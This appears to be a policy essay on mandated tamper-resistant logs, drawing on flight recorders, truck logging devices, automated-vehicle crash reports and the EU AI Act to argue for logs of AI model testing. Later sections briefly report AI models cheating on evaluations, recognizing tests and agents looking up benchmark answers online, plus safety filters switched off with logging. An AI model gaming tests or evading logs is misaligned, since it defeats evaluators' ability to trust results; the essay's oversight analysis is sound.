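People who write a report afterwards already know how things turned out, so they can leave out a failed test or describe it vaguely. They also have to decide to write the report at all. AI21, for example, disclosed its training figures for one model but not for the next. An automatic log records events without anyone deciding to, so hiding something takes a deliberate act, such as switching off the equipment or altering a file. That act may itself be an offence and can leave traces. In the earlier inequality, the cost of complying, c, falls to almost nothing once the equipment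 is running, and the chance of detection, p, rises.

This advantage depends on four properties. A log needs automatic capture, because a person who decides what to record can skip the embarrassing events. It needs resistance to editing, so that its owner cannot tidy it up before an inspection. A set retention period stops the owner from deleting it before anyone thinks to ask. And someone outside must have access, or the only readers will be people with a reason to keep quiet. Existing mandates supply these properties unevenly:

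| | Automatic capture | Resistance to editing | Retention | Outside reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight recorder | Yes | Strong | Last 2 hours of voice, or 25 on new aircraft | Accident investigators |
| Truck driver's log | Yes, for driving time | Weak if the device's maker helps to falsify it | 6 months | Roadside inspectors |
| Automated-vehicle crash report | No, the company writes it | The company cannot edit it after filing | Held by the regulator | The regulator and, with redactions, the public |
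| EU log for high-risk AI, from December 2027 | Yes | No specific rule | At least 6 months | Authorities, on request |

The drug-trial register's dated versions also resist editing, but sponsors type in the entries themselves.

### Flight recorders

The United States withdrew two flight recorder requirements before one lasted. After a series of airline crashes, the Civil Aeronautics Board, then the American aviation regulator, required certain airlines to carry a simple recorder from April 1941, according to a reposted official chronology, aiREFORM's *This Day in FAA History*. The board repealed that rule in June 1944 because wartime shortages kept airlines from maintaining the devices. It tried again in 1947, stating in *Flight Recorders for Scheduled Air Carrier Operations* (1947) that recorders were now available, but withdrew the second rule in 1948 after finding that no reliable recorder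 was available.

The third attempt was also controversial, as the Civil Aeronautics Board's *Flight Recorders* (1957) shows. Supporters thought recorders might have helped explain about 25% of the accidents the board's analysts had studied. Opponents expected them to help with very few, put the cost to scheduled airlines at about $9 million over five years, and doubted that the one available device was reliable. The board compromised by covering only large aircraft certified to fly above 25,000 feet. Nobody had much experience of airline flights at that height, so the data would be especially useful, and the recorder would cost little compared with the aircraft. The regulator dropped the altitude limit in 1960.

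The requirements have grown a great deal since then. The table draws on Grossi's *Aviation Recorder Overview* (2006) and on *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), the latest rule from today's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

| Date | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 1957 | Record time, altitude, airspeed, heading and vertical acceleration |
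| 1966–1967 | Record the last 30 minutes of sound in the cockpit |
| 1972 | Record more measurements, such as engine thrust, on designs certified after September 1969 |
| 1987–1988 | Replace foil recorders with digital ones, and record 28 measurements on new large airliners |
| 1997 | Record 88 measurements on airliners built after August 2002 |
| 2026 | Keep 25 hours of cockpit sound, up from 2, on new aircraft |

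The recorder requirement still drifted out of date. The 1972 rule exempted aircraft of older designs, even those not yet built, so a new Boeing 737 could fly under the 1957 requirements until the late 1980s. Accident investigators asked for better recorders throughout those years, but the FAA repeatedly refused because of the cost. It acted after a series of prominent accidents in the early 1980s, and again after two fatal 737 crashes.

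The equipment also had faults that only accidents exposed. Airlines mounted many early recorders near the cockpit or in a wheel well, where fire and impact destroyed them, so the FAA had them moved towards the tail and raised the shock test from 100 to 1,000 times the force of gravity. Some recorders reused their tape, and a later rule required these to protect the data automatically after a crash. In 1998 the recorders on Swissair flight 111 stopped nearly six minutes before the aircraft hit the sea, because they ran on the aircraft's failing electrical supply. Investigators asked for an independent power source in March 1999. The FAA agreed within ten days and promised to propose a rule by the end of the summer, but did not do so until February 2005.

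### Who reads the recorder

After an accident, the recorder usually goes to a laboratory at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator. Congress created the NTSB in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA. In 1974 Congress moved it out of the department because an accident may reveal a fault in the department's own rules. According to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*, Congress reasoned that an investigator had to be "totally separate and independent" from every other federal agency.

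This separation helps explain why the recorder rules kept growing. The NTSB had a professional interest in better data and did not answer to the agency that was refusing to require it. But it can only make recommendations. It reports that recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 12,700 recommendations it has closed, and roughly 2,800 others are still open.

In July 2017, an Air Canada crew approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway and flew over two waiting aircraft before climbing away. By the time the airline's officials learned how serious the event was, the voice recorder, which records over old audio, had erased the crew's conversation. The NTSB asked for 25-hour recorders in October 2018, listing 14 investigations since 2003 with the same problem. By January 2024 it had counted at least 14 more. Congress required the longer recordings that May, and the FAA's own rule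 followed in February 2026, five years after Europe began requiring them on new large aircraft.

A recorder can therefore capture data automatically, sit in a sealed case and be read by an independent party, and still fail because it doesn't keep the data long enough. The fix was cheap. The FAA estimated that a 25-hour recorder adds at most $5,209 to the price of a new aircraft, whereas replacing the recorder on an existing one costs about $25,000 or more.

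Thirty-seven of the 114 comments on the proposal raised privacy concerns. Pilots and their unions feared leaks, discipline and prosecution, and some thought crews would talk less freely in the cockpit, which could cause accidents. The FAA is not allowed to use the recordings to fine pilots or take away their licences. It had made a similar promise decades earlier to encourage operators to install recorders voluntarily. But pilots are not fully protected, because the FAA has no control over what an airline does with a recorder after the agency returns it.

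The flight recorder is strong evidence that a mandated log can last and improve for almost 70 years. It is weaker evidence of how many lives such a log saves, because aviation became safer for many other reasons in that time.

### Truck logs: better records without fewer crashes

American law limits how long truck drivers may drive, to prevent accidents caused by fatigue. Drivers used to record their hours in paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration made electronic logging devices compulsory for most drivers in *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015). The mandate took effect on 18 December 2017, with light enforcement until 1 April 2018. The government expected it to prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

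Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, tested whether it did. They used data from four million roadside inspections and every federally recorded truck crash between January 2017 and September 2018, according to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*. Many of the largest trucking companies had installed the devices years before, so the mandate changed little for them. The researchers compared eight of these companies with small ones that had waited.

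Hours violations fell by 43% among companies with a single truck. In an earlier version of the research, reported by Supply Chain Dive, the share of all inspections that found an hours violation fell from 6% before the mandate to 3.8% under light enforcement and 2.5% under strict enforcement. About three-fifths of the drop came before strict enforcement began, so the devices alone may have caused much of it, although drivers also knew that penalties were coming.

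But violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely, rose by 26% among single-truck companies. Scott and colleagues call this "offense displacement". Suppose a driver has ten hours to cover 600 miles, an average of 60 miles an hour. If a delay takes one of those hours, the driver can stop early and lose pay, falsify the log, or average 67 miles an hour. The device made falsifying harder, so some drivers apparently chose to speed. Crashes among small companies did not fall and may have risen. Earlier research had linked fatal truck crashes much more strongly to unsafe driving than to fatigue.

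The result on crashes is less certain than the result on hours, because crashes are much rarer than violations and the data cover less than nine months after the mandate, only five of them under strict enforcement. Eight large companies are also an imperfect comparison for people who own one truck. Still, if the mandate had prevented crashes on the scale the government predicted, the improvement should have appeared among the small companies. A log can evidently improve the behaviour it records without improving the outcome that behaviour was supposed to affect.

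The logs have proved less secure than they looked. On 12 November 2026, FMCSA removed 133 logging devices from its approved list, its largest removal so far (Lockridge, 2026, *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List*). Some providers had allegedly let trucking companies phone a support line to erase driving time, or had uploaded false logs during inspections. Other logs showed trucks travelling at up to 130 miles an hour. A 600-mile trip logged at that speed takes 4.6 hours instead of the 10 it would take at 60 miles an hour, which makes the driver appear more rested.

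These devices got onto the list because their makers certified them. FMCSA had not historically tested devices or checked their makers' claims before listing them, though it tightened the process in December 2025, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification* (Lockridge, 2026) explains that the industry's main association now wants independent certification. The mandate had moved the conflict of interest from drivers, who wrote their logs by hand, to the companies selling the devices, whose customers may prefer a device that lets them falsify logs.

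In a December 2026 analysis of roadside inspections, trucking companies cited for tampering with electronic logging devices had crash rates 55.7% higher than others (Lockridge, 2026, *ELD Tampering Associated With Higher Crash Rates and Out of Service Rates*). This suggests that evidence of tampering can help inspectors find dangerous companies. It doesn't show that tampering causes crashes, because a company that falsifies its logs probably neglects its brakes as well.

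### Crash reports from automated vehicles

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, ordered companies to report serious crashes involving automated vehicles within a day, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA institutes ADAS crash reporting* (2021). The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving at least some of the time, and Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver stays attentive. A crash counts if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company must still report it if the software handed control back to the driver at the last moment.

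NHTSA has amended the order three times. It eased the requirements most clearly in *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect that June:

| | 2021 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for serious crashes | 1 day | 5 days |
| Level 2 crash serious only because a vehicle needed towing | Report | No report |
| Automated-driving crash with damage of $1,000 or less | Report monthly | Report only if the vehicle crashed alone or hit something |
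| Crash that another company has already reported | Report | Report only if there is materially different information |

A company therefore no longer has to report a Level 2 crash that left a car undriveable, as long as no airbag opened, nobody went to hospital and no pedestrian or cyclist was struck. It also does not have to report a crash in which another car bumped into its driverless taxi and did minor damage.

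NHTSA said it wanted to keep the safety benefits of reporting while "reducing unnecessary burdens". Its chief counsel said companies should be able to develop faster and spend less time on unnecessary process, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). Some of the changes are easy to justify given the order's original purpose of finding dangerous defects. Duplicate reports add work and can lead people to count a crash twice. Extending the deadline to five days does little harm if it makes reports more accurate. Dropping the Level 2 towing cases is harder to defend, since a crash that disables a car may well reveal a defect, and far more people drive Level 2 cars than ride in driverless ones.

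The change also damages the statistics. Suppose a company's Level 2 cars have 100 reportable crashes a month under the old rule, and 30 of them are reportable only because a vehicle was towed. The company's count falls to 70 under the new rule, which looks like a 30% improvement even though its cars crash just as often. Researchers can correct for this by removing tow-only crashes from the older data, but they can't recover what companies no longer report.

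Even before the amendments, these reports had only some of the advantages of a log. A company writes each one after it learns of a crash, and it can ask NHTSA to keep three parts confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of what happened. Those are among the most useful parts for working out why the vehicle crashed. But the penalties are serious, at up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

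The order has survived a change of administration, although some people had expected NHTSA to repeal it, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. But it is temporary. Its terms say it lapses three years after April 2025, while Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* gave the expiry date as April 2026. The same article reported that NHTSA planned to propose a permanent version in November 2025. A permanent rule would be harder to narrow, because NHTSA would normally have to publish a proposal and consider public comments first.

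### What a log of AI tests would hold

Developers write system cards after testing, when they already know the results. A log of the tests would let an outsider check what the developer chose to include.

| What the log holds | What a reader could check |
|---|---|
| The exact model version | Whether the developer tested the model it released |
| Prompts and tools | Whether testers tried hard to draw out the model's abilities |
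| Settings, including any cap on computing | Whether a low score came from a low cap |
| Every run, numbered and dated, including failures | Whether the developer picked the most convenient result |
| Full transcripts | Whether the model cheated, refused or recognized the test |

The list of runs matters most for detecting selective reporting. Suppose a developer has promised stricter safeguards for any model that can complete 15% of a set of 100 dangerous tasks, and its new model's true rate is 20%. A single run has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. If the developer runs the test ten times, and the errors are independent, the lowest score will average about 14%. The developer could truthfully publish that score, and the model would appear to be below the threshold. A log would show all ten runs, with an average near 20%. A log would also have exposed the private variants on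 Chatbot Arena.

Transcripts let other people redo the scoring. For example, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted attempts in which the model had cheated. A second evaluator with the transcripts could decide for itself which attempts were cheating and calculate its own estimate.

Developers can make such a log resistant to editing with a hash chain. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the text produces a different one. If eₙ is the nth entry in the log, its fingerprint is

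hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Each fingerprint depends on the one before it, so altering an old entry changes every later fingerprint. A developer could send the latest fingerprint to an outside body every day. The fingerprints would reveal nothing about the tests, but the outside body could use them to prove that the developer had rewritten an old entry.

A hash chain cannot reveal a run that nobody logged. An inspector could look for missing runs by comparing the log with records of computer use, since a large test uses processors even if nobody logs it. The logging also needs to be separate from the system it records. The setting that turned off Anthropic's bioweapon filters on its contractor platforms also turned off the logs, much as the Swissair recorders lost power along with the aircraft.

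The truck study suggests another limit. If developers had to log formal safety tests, they might do more of their testing informally, or run fewer tests in the areas most likely to produce bad results. A logging rule therefore works better alongside a rule specifying which tests they must run.

### The EU's delayed logging duty

The EU's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, to make the systems record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs are meant to help people trace dangerous situations and monitor how the systems work. Both the builders and the organizations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Authorities can demand access if they give a reason.

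These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus came into force, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The official reason, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, was that the technical standards and other support that companies needed to comply were not ready.

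This is a fair reason for a delay, because a company can hardly build a log to a standard that does not exist. The Civil Aeronautics Board faced a similar problem in the 1940s and, according to Grossi, extended the deadline for its first recorder rule three times before repealing it. The EU has at least set a new fixed date, but legislators could move it again, and companies that expect another delay have less reason to prepare.

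The duty would also do little for the evaluation of new models, even if it took effect on time. It covers events while a high-risk system is operating, so the logs could help show why a hiring tool rejected certain applicants. But it does not require developers to log every test they run on a model before release.

### Voluntary transcripts and Anthropic's central records

Some researchers already publish their test records. HELM, a Stanford University project that began comparing language models in 2022, released the prompts and answers behind its scores. In 2025, Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard released the full logs of more than 20,000 test runs. Its researchers searched the logs and found that some AI agents had looked for the benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task, which the final scores alone would not have shown.

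This kind of publication gives readers more than a system card does, but the developer still decides what to release and can stop at any time. A developer that published only its best transcripts might mislead readers more than one that published none, because the examples would look like evidence.

In February 2026, Anthropic set a non-binding roadmap goal of keeping central records of all its critical AI development. The records became a policy requirement in November, when Anthropic declared that it had met its automated-research threshold, but it can still amend that policy.

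Records of this scope could cover far more than safety tests, including how a company trained a model and who changed its safeguards. But the February announcement set no retention period and gave outsiders no right to read them. METR's team at Anthropic may see some of them under its current terms, which Anthropic can end. The records would become a mandated log only if someone other than Anthropic could require them.

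### Privacy, secrecy and cost

Test logs raise fewer privacy problems than logs of customers' conversations, because testers write most of the prompts. Customer logs are much more sensitive and need stricter limits on who may read them. Staff also have reason to worry about surveillance. LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes* describes how the truck mandate became the basis for wider monitoring by employers, who had to buy the devices anyway and could use their other monitoring features. A rule for AI companies could forbid managers from using safety logs to judge ordinary performance. The FAA's experience with pilots suggests that such a limit should bind the employer as well as the regulator.

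Developers have a stronger case on trade secrets, since prompts, settings and failed experiments can help a competitor. That justifies restricting access to the log, but not failing to keep one. Airlines must give cockpit recordings to investigators but not to other airlines. A developer could likewise publish the number of runs and the range of scores, and show the full log only to an outside evaluator.

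Security concerns support the same conclusion. A transcript in which a model gives useful advice about biological weapons is dangerous to publish, and a public log of any test reveals its questions, which later models may then learn. Keeping such transcripts in a central store instead would attract thieves. Developers could reduce the danger by encrypting the most sensitive entries and dividing the keys between themselves and the outside evaluator, but this would slow urgent investigations.

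Storage is unlikely to be a serious obstacle for test logs. Princeton's logs contain about 2.5 billion tokens, or 10 gigabytes of text at roughly four characters per token, which would fit on a phone. The tests cost about $40,000. Logging everything that a widely used model writes for its customers would take far more space, so a rule for ordinary use might keep only a random sample and anything the safeguards flagged. Reading the logs costs more than storing them. AI can search them quickly, but a developer that relies on its own model to find that model's misbehaviour is again letting the subject of the examination help conduct it.
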